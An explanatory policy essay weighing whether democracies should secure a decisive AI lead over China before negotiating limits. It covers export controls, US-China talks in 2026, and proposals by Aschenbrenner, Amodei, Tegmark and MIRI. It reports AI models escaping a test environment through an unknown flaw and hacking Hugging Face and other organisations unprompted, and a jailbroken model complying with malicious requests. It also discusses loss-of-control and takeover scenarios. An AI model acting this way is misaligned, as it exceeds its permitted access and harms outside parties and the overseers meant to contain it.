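# Building a decisive democratic AI lead before negotiating with China

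## What a lead in AI is, and what there is to negotiate about

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat the technology as a source of wealth and military strength, and officials on both sides have said it carries serious risks. The United States and its democratic allies can negotiate with China now over limits that would bind both sides, or they can first become so strong in AI that China must accept their terms.

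"Lead first" is the view that a coalition of democracies should secure a large lead in AI and only then offer its rivals terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version in 2024 and called it an entente strategy. Under "limits first", the rivals would agree to limits on AI development before either has a decisive lead, meaning one so large that the side behind could no longer resist the leader militarily or economically.

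### Models, chips and months

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its makers start with a very large set of numbers, called weights, and use an algorithm to adjust them as the model processes vast quantities of text and other data, until it performs well. The finished weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

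Building a model is expensive, and most of the money goes on compute, meaning the advanced chips and the calculations done on them to train and run the model. A company with more compute can train larger models, try more experiments and run more copies of a model at once. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the China specialist Kyle Chan (2026) compared American and Chinese spending for a committee of the US House of Representatives in April. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026.

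Chips are also physical goods that few companies can make, so a government can withhold them, which it cannot do with an idea. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. As Chan recounts, the first Trump administration stopped the Chinese company Huawei from having chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. It also blocked sales to China of the Dutch firm ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. The Biden administration added controls on AI chips and chip-making tools in October 2022 and in 2023. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to use an older type and print a single layer in several passes, so more chips come out faulty and each working one costs more.

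The controls leave some trade open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres outside China, but the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November.

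Analysts usually measure a lead by how many months the follower needs to match the leader's best system. If an American model released in January reaches a certain score on tests of mathematics and programming, and the first Chinese model to reach that score appears in August, the lead on those tests is seven months. Other tests may give a different number. The comparison also covers only released models, so the gap looks smaller than it is if an American company keeps its best system in-house, and larger if a Chinese company does. In April Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

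A lead of this kind is a poor measure of how widely each country uses AI. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about putting existing AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and robots. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A country can therefore be months behind by this measure and still be ahead in some of what it wants from AI.

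The follower also has cheaper ways to catch up than repeating the leader's work. One is distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed those it found to several Chinese laboratories. Chan considers the campaigns serious but thinks they do not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

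Some people expect the gap of several months to grow, even if it doesn't sound like much to bargain with now. They expect this because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. Progress now depends partly on the number of skilled researchers and the hours they can work. If AI systems could do the same work, a company with enough compute could run thousands of them day and night. Each better model would then speed up work on the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. If a country reached this point four months before its rival and its research then ran ten times as fast, it would make forty months' worth of progress in those four months. The figures are invented, but they show how a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American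 Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says that a leading AI company has said models are already helping to automate the development of their successors. People disagree about how far the process can go before chips or slow experiments hold it back.

### What terms could cover

The same report argues that the two governments can talk without trusting each other, as long as they agree on how bad a loss of control over AI would be. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. The companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. An accident like this can start in one country and cause damage in the other.

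An agreement on the pace of development would be the most far-reaching. Governments could, for instance, cap the compute used in a single training run or agree to stop when tests reveal a particular dangerous ability. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. As the Center for American Progress notes, the letter did not define how the pacing would work. Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions for talks that month, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked that genuine security threats be distinguished from mere technological competition.

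Limits on dangerous uses would apply to what people do with AI models rather than to their development, and would mainly target cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. Companies would block certain requests, and the two countries would warn each other of suspicious patterns. Chan argues for doing this jointly because an attacker can spread requests across American and Chinese models and exploit differences between the companies' safety rules. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the United States had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about such attacks.

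Terms on military AI would set which decisions a machine may make. The narrowest version would cover only the launch of nuclear weapons. Broader versions would also cover conventional operations or the choice of individual targets, where armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and sort intelligence.

The spread of model weights is a separate matter because many Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download, while most of the top American models are available only as a paid service. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have them, so a limit on publishing dangerous models would have to apply before release. The Center for American Progress reports that the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and took them off the market for weeks, while its voluntary framework for advanced models exempts Chinese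 open-weight ones. President Xi Jinping has promoted openness as central to China's AI strategy, but he has also said that AI must always remain under human control, which some experts read as a hint that China might restrict open models if security problems arose.

Any of these limits raises the question of how each side would check that the other was keeping to it. Inspection could involve outside audits of companies, joint testing of models, or checks on chips and data centres. The CCTV post demanded that the United States investigate its own companies and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict anything. A Chinese proposal mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. In an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what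 developers must do before they release a system.

The remaining subject is a share in the benefits, which would be an offer rather than a prohibition. It could include chips, access to the best models, or the medicines and other products that AI helps to create. Licences for the H200 already work somewhat like this, although Bessent said China had placed few orders as it tried to build its own chips. Safety research could also be shared. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest work on keeping AI systems under control, because it argues that everyone is safer if a rival's models are controllable too. It does not propose sharing other American technology.

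### Official contact, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The agreement covered only that decision, not the development of AI.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The best-documented results concern trade and investment, for which the two governments set up standing boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits, but does not specify what the May meeting settled. The September AI talks followed up on the May meeting.

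Those talks took place in the United States alongside the eighth round of trade consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

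The United States calls the second arrangement the "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Chinese sources call it the China–US AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which does not yet exist. The American title therefore does not mean that the governments have agreed to discuss limits on such systems.

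The announcement left the incident channel largely undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text, found no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify using the channel and no account of what each side would have to share. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

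In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new American chip restrictions followed six days later, and Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen.

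Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but it rests on his account. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but Centrum.cz points out that it names no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement would be enough or who would check.

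Trump described the meeting more loosely. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Whether it took place that day and what it produced are unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

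## The case for securing the lead first and offering terms afterwards

The United States and China began their AI dialogue in 2026, when American models were only months ahead of Chinese ones. People who favour securing the lead first think far-reaching limits have little chance in those conditions, because each side can still hope to win and would gain a great deal by cheating. They would wait to make a serious offer until China could no longer expect to catch up.

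Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for this order in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Amodei sketched his entente strategy four months later, and he and his company have returned to the subject several times since. Both argue that advanced AI will settle the balance of power between states, that a close race for it would push everyone to neglect safety, and that a treaty between evenly matched rivals would not last. If one side gained a large lead, they say, the other would lose hope of winning and accept a deal.

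### From military power to a bargain

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each more capable than the best humans and working around the clock. If some of them designed weapons, the country might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to suggest what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at twenty to thirty years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died.

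Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring a comparable advantage. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities with nuclear weapons does not have to accept terms, but he believes superintelligence would overcome this obstacle too: better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow such projects. But the argument depends on the leader having some way to counter nuclear weapons, because China could otherwise use its arsenal to resist.

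Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, with, for example, ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on weapons research. It compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The numbers of years that Amodei and Aschenbrenner give are judgements, not results derived from a model of how research turns into weapons, and a good deal of the argument depends on them.

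If AI brings this much power, it matters who holds it. Aschenbrenner writes that a ruler whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, and could make a dictatorship permanent. He says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He also does not claim to know the right values, so he trusts political systems in which people can disagree and correct mistakes. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, adds that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and that AI could do their work. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities.

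Even a democratic victory could end badly if the margin were narrow. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would rush through recursive self-improvement for fear that China was about to do the same, and could not risk stopping if something looked wrong. A two-year lead would give it time to stop. Anthropic argues that when a Chinese competitor is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them.

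Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common trick for getting past safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they are weaker evidence that a close race is the cause. American companies would also keep competing with one another even if China were years behind.

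Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that the rivals will sign a treaty to slow down together. Governments will take the danger seriously only when they believe that AI is immensely powerful, and by then they will also believe that a country a few months behind could stay behind for good. Each would have a motive to break the treaty by starting a crash programme, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

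Aschenbrenner contrasts limits on AI with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated and built more still faced devastating retaliation. If both had disarmed completely, the first to build a handful of warheads in secret could have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks limits on AI would resemble complete disarmament, because the technology is changing fast and a small head start might be decisive.

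This depends on the same premise as his claim about military power. If a few months' advantage is decisive, a treaty between equals is fragile and a lead is very valuable. If an AI advantage takes much longer to become a weapons advantage, there is less to gain from cheating and the other side has time to notice and respond, so an early agreement looks easier to keep. But then two years might also not be enough to make China give in. The argument is strongest if AI progress is very fast and weapons follow quickly, and people who doubt either will see less reason to delay negotiations.

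Aschenbrenner would offer terms once it was clear that the United States was going to win decisively, when China and other adversaries would know they could not win the race. The coalition would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those countries would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. The offer would be made partly out of generosity and partly to make a first strike less attractive. He expects the incentive to strike to be enormous just before one side pulls away for good, since attacking the leader's data centres might be the follower's last chance.

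His precedent is American nuclear policy. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology, those countries joined a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement. The precedent fits small and middle-sized states better than it fits China. By the time of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow drafted the treaty together, largely to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons too.

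### What each version offers China

Amodei presented the entente strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. Amodei took the name "entente" from what he said was a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on security. Max Tegmark, a physicist and critic of the strategy, attributes the term to both Amodei and RAND.

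In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI, offered to a growing circle of countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. According to the commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he also wanted the benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing with democracies. AI would then defeat their censorship, which would help make their societies democratic.

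The two 2024 proposals contradict each other on this point. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave the Chinese government alone, while Amodei would offer it prosperity and then help to take away one of its main means of control. Chinese leaders would have to consider whether accepting Amodei's terms would mean losing power at home a little later. Both proposals would also leave China behind permanently, and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that does this.

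The proposals that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 differ again:

| Version | Size of lead | Moment of the offer | What China would get | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | About two years | When the United States is clearly going to win | Noninterference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | Its attempt to win; it would accept safety and nonproliferation rules |
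| Entente strategy, October 2024 | Military superiority, with no figure in months | As the coalition grows | A share in the benefits of AI | Competition with the democracies and, in time, censorship |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | After the lead, with expert talks on safety before it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | No figure | Open from the start to any country that meets the standards | Chips, shared benefits and common defence, as a member | Repression that relies on AI |

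Anthropic describes the lead in much more detail than the deal that would follow. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chip-making machines and curb distillation. If all that happens, the company thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead in AI capabilities by 2028, with its lead still growing. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. It expects Washington to gain leverage over Beijing on AI rules, strategic competition and trade, but it doesn't specify any terms or say what China would receive.

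Anthropic supports discussions with Chinese AI experts now about risks that both countries face, although it expects them to go better when the United States is far ahead. On its account, experts can already share methods for testing models, and only a broader agreement on who may build what has to wait for the lead.

Anthropic also sees the contest differently from Aschenbrenner, who expects one side to win. It is wary of the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it describes a continuing competition in which China might make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. This view may well be more realistic, but if it is right, China has less reason to sign an agreement. China may settle for what it can get if it knows it has lost, but if it is eighteen months behind in a contest without an end, it can decide to wait and keep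 building its own chips.

Two other Americans had proposed coalitions in July 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post for a US-led group of like-minded countries that would protect AI companies from theft, build data centres and power plants, agree on rules for exports and investment, and set international norms. *Chips for Peace*, by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe in the online journal Lawfare, proposed a coalition whose members would regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use their control of advanced chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

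Amodei's essay of June 2026 resembles O'Keefe's plan more than Aschenbrenner's. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, work together on approving new medicines, and defend one another with AI. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Amodei doesn't specify a lead that the coalition must reach before it offers membership. The offer is open from the start, and the pressure to accept it grows as membership becomes more valuable and staying out becomes a greater disadvantage.

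China would find the coalition's standards hard to meet. Amodei writes that members keep full authority over their own affairs but must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. China would have to give that up to join, and Amodei offers Beijing no easier terms. His plan does not depend on China agreeing, because he expects the coalition to leave democracies well placed to "contain and outcompete" the governments that stay committed to repression.

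### Talking to China before the lead is secure

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress, beginning soon, which none of the earlier texts had made their central request. His first reason was that recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up AI progress since the summer. His second was one of the hacks disclosed in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A lead over China would not prevent such an accident, because it could just as easily begin in an American company.

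Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that the steps need not come "strictly in order".

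According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he described four levels of agreement with China for the last step. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement falls between them, modelled on the SALT negotiations, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their numbers of missiles. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

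Amodei said that month that he hoped Trump and Xi could agree on the lowest level, the bioweapons ban, at their September meeting. He called a speed limit a longer-term aim and expected it to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to press on. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), quotes these remarks to ridicule them. American models were then months ahead, well short of the 12 to 24 months in his company's paper, so he was not waiting for that lead before seeking a first agreement between governments.

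The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed tighter limits on chips and chip-making machines, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. He also acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

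At the end of November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summed up his China policy as coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident channel but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project noted that the new essay seldom mentioned international coordination. He inferred that Amodei thinks a slowdown at home could make the risks very small without China's participation.

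Amodei therefore no longer wants every agreement to wait for a secure lead. In his company's May paper, favourable terms depended on a lead that the democracies did not yet have. Since September he has wanted governments to seek narrow agreements at once, work towards broader ones, and protect the lead while they negotiate. He has not offered to trade away any of that lead. He would keep the chip controls whatever China agreed to, so the narrow agreements depend on a shared fear of accidents and terrorism.

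The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if China slows down too. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and American companies halve their pace for a year. They would make six months' worth of progress while Chinese companies made twelve, and the lead would shrink to two months. The controls would have to halve China's pace as well to preserve the eight-month lead.

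The columnist also cites a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, which models a race between two players. The four variables are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on the values of these variables, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist says Amodei's essay fits the last case. He reports that in the model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a smaller supply of chips does not make it stop.

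If this is right, a coalition that wants restraint should put more effort into convincing Beijing of the danger and less into chip controls. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with China. Chip controls could still matter in such a model by widening the capability gap, since a follower far enough behind may never be able to exploit the leader's pause.

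### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic sells access to AI models, and it would gain from each of the main policies in its *2028* paper. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, measures against distillation protect its product, and government support for American AI exports widens its market. The scenario the company hopes for may be good for democracy, but it would also benefit Anthropic greatly, because Chinese AI firms would not compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies".

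Critics have repeatedly raised the conflict of interest. Semafor summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay as a call for democracies to outpace autocracies quickly but carefully, while Quartz saw it as partly "a positioning statement". The September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing for a public listing that The New Indian Express expected to value it at more than two trillion dollars. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be reconciled, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. He also thought outside evaluators would achieve little without a government that could punish companies, as it can punish banks.

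Chinese state media made a harsher version of the charge. The Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump was also suspicious. According to a columnist in The New Indian Express, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The columnist answered with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit.

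Amodei replies in the November essay that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The clearest case involving China dates from September 2025, when Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, even those headquartered in other countries. A firm that cared only about sales would have kept these customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the wider record as mixed, with Anthropic sometimes doing the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes not.

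Giving up those customers is some evidence of sincerity, but the conflict of interest remains. A company could lose sales to Chinese-owned firms and still gain overall if export controls kept its strongest foreign competitors from catching up. Other companies have the opposite interest, such as Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. The conflict matters most where Anthropic supplies its own evidence, as it does on distillation, and where it makes forecasts, such as the 12-to-24-month lead. It matters much less to the question of whether a treaty between equals would hold, which anyone can judge without relying on the company's figures.

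## The case for agreeing limits before anyone has a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the winner of the race to be able to control the AI it has built. The physicist Max Tegmark disputed this in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), published in the same month as Amodei's entente proposal. Tegmark defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as a human.

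Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, rather than an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He argues that companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. A democratic victory would then be no better than a Chinese one, since the machines would take power from both governments. He adds that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.

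Tegmark's argument depends on AGI arriving before the means to control it. By 2024, several leading researchers thought AGI was likely within five to fifteen years. Work on control had gone more slowly than many of them expected. Tegmark complains that most of this work trains language models not to say harmful things, which may leave the models with harmful goals that they have learned to hide. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company with a good plan would have every reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would still want its competitors to keep control of their machines.

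The people Tegmark criticises accept that AI smarter than humans could escape control, but they predict that it won't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. At those odds the race is a terrible gamble, but the winner would probably survive it. One reader who replied to Tegmark suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than such a catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it, while people who fear losing control of AI tend to think it is much less likely. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to race.

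Newer evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could hack. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a computer with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse requests. The incident is good evidence that a leading company could not contain the models it had in 2026, but weaker evidence that nobody will ever control better ones.

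Tegmark's own plan begins with each country setting binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, rather than with a treaty. Companies could sell any system that met the standards. He calls such systems "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals. AGI developers would have to show in numbers how unlikely a loss of control was, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. The standards would cover development as well as sale. Each government would adopt them to protect its own country, and the United States and China would later align their rules and press other countries to follow.

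China would need no reward for agreeing to limits, because a machine that overthrew the American government would overthrow the Chinese one too. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may already worry more about a reckless American company than about Chinese ones. But the plan depends on both governments sharing Tegmark's view of the danger. If either believes it can control AGI, it will see the other's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

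### Bargaining while the winner is unknown

Other arguments for early limits work even if a loss of control is far from certain. One is that countries accept even-handed rules more readily when none of them knows who will be ahead, which political economists call a veil of uncertainty. Suppose that winning an unrestrained race is worth 10 points to a country, losing is worth minus 20, and equal limits leave both countries at zero. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose 5 points by racing, and both prefer the limits. If one country's chance rises to 80 per cent, it expects to gain 4 points by racing and no longer wants the limits. Its rival now expects to lose 14 points and wants them more than before. The numbers are invented, but any country that is confident enough of winning will prefer to race.

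The United States may have passed that point already. American models were months ahead in 2026, and *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026) put the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Equal limits would also set the United States back more than China. Freezing the present gap would keep China behind permanently, and Salib expects China to refuse that. If the two governments set a common ceiling instead, China could catch up. American negotiators would have to give up an advantage they already hold, and uncertainty about the future makes that only a little easier.

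The same example suggests that a leader has less reason to bargain as its lead grows. Supporters of a large lead reply that it brings leverage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead to gain more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. They also recommend work on diplomacy and technology for checking agreements. A larger lead would probably help Washington get the terms it wanted, but it might also change what Washington wanted, since a country that expects to win gains more from limits on its rival than from limits on itself.

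Fear of an accident could keep the leading country interested in mutual limits. Suppose the race also carries a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 100 points. The country with an 80 per cent chance of winning now expects to lose more than 6 points by racing, so it prefers the agreement again. Its beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as the size of its lead.

A further argument for early limits is that the leader may discover late that it cannot safely continue. Stopping alone would help only until its rival reached the same point. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The leader would therefore have to ask China to stop too, after years of withholding chips and seeking military superiority. Chinese officials could easily suspect a trick to hold them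 back while American work continued in secret.

They might believe it more readily if the two sides had been sharing evidence all along. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it observes in its own models and how it responds. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, wanted American officials to open the September 2026 talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side.

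The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants would weaken this argument, because the leader could stop for a time on its own. A slowdown may also shorten the lead by fewer months than it lasts, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American work. But Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades, and nobody proposes a lead that long.

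### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft agreement is among the most detailed proposals for setting limits first. The United States and China would lead a coalition, bring in as many other countries as possible, and be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement.

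The coalition would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for narrow purposes such as self-driving cars.

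Inspectors would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and check whether their owners were training models or only running them. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need to enter the buildings, because devices for checking a chip's use remotely are still at an early stage.

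The draft also bans research aimed at more capable general models, which Scher and colleagues admit is unattractive. They think the ban is necessary because better methods cut the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years from now, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

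Members would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The restrictions would last until researchers had built a record of solving safety problems over several years and governments could manage other dangers, such as misuse and concentrated power. The authors acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay useful technology, risk leaking secrets through inspections and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.

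### A request for the means to slow down

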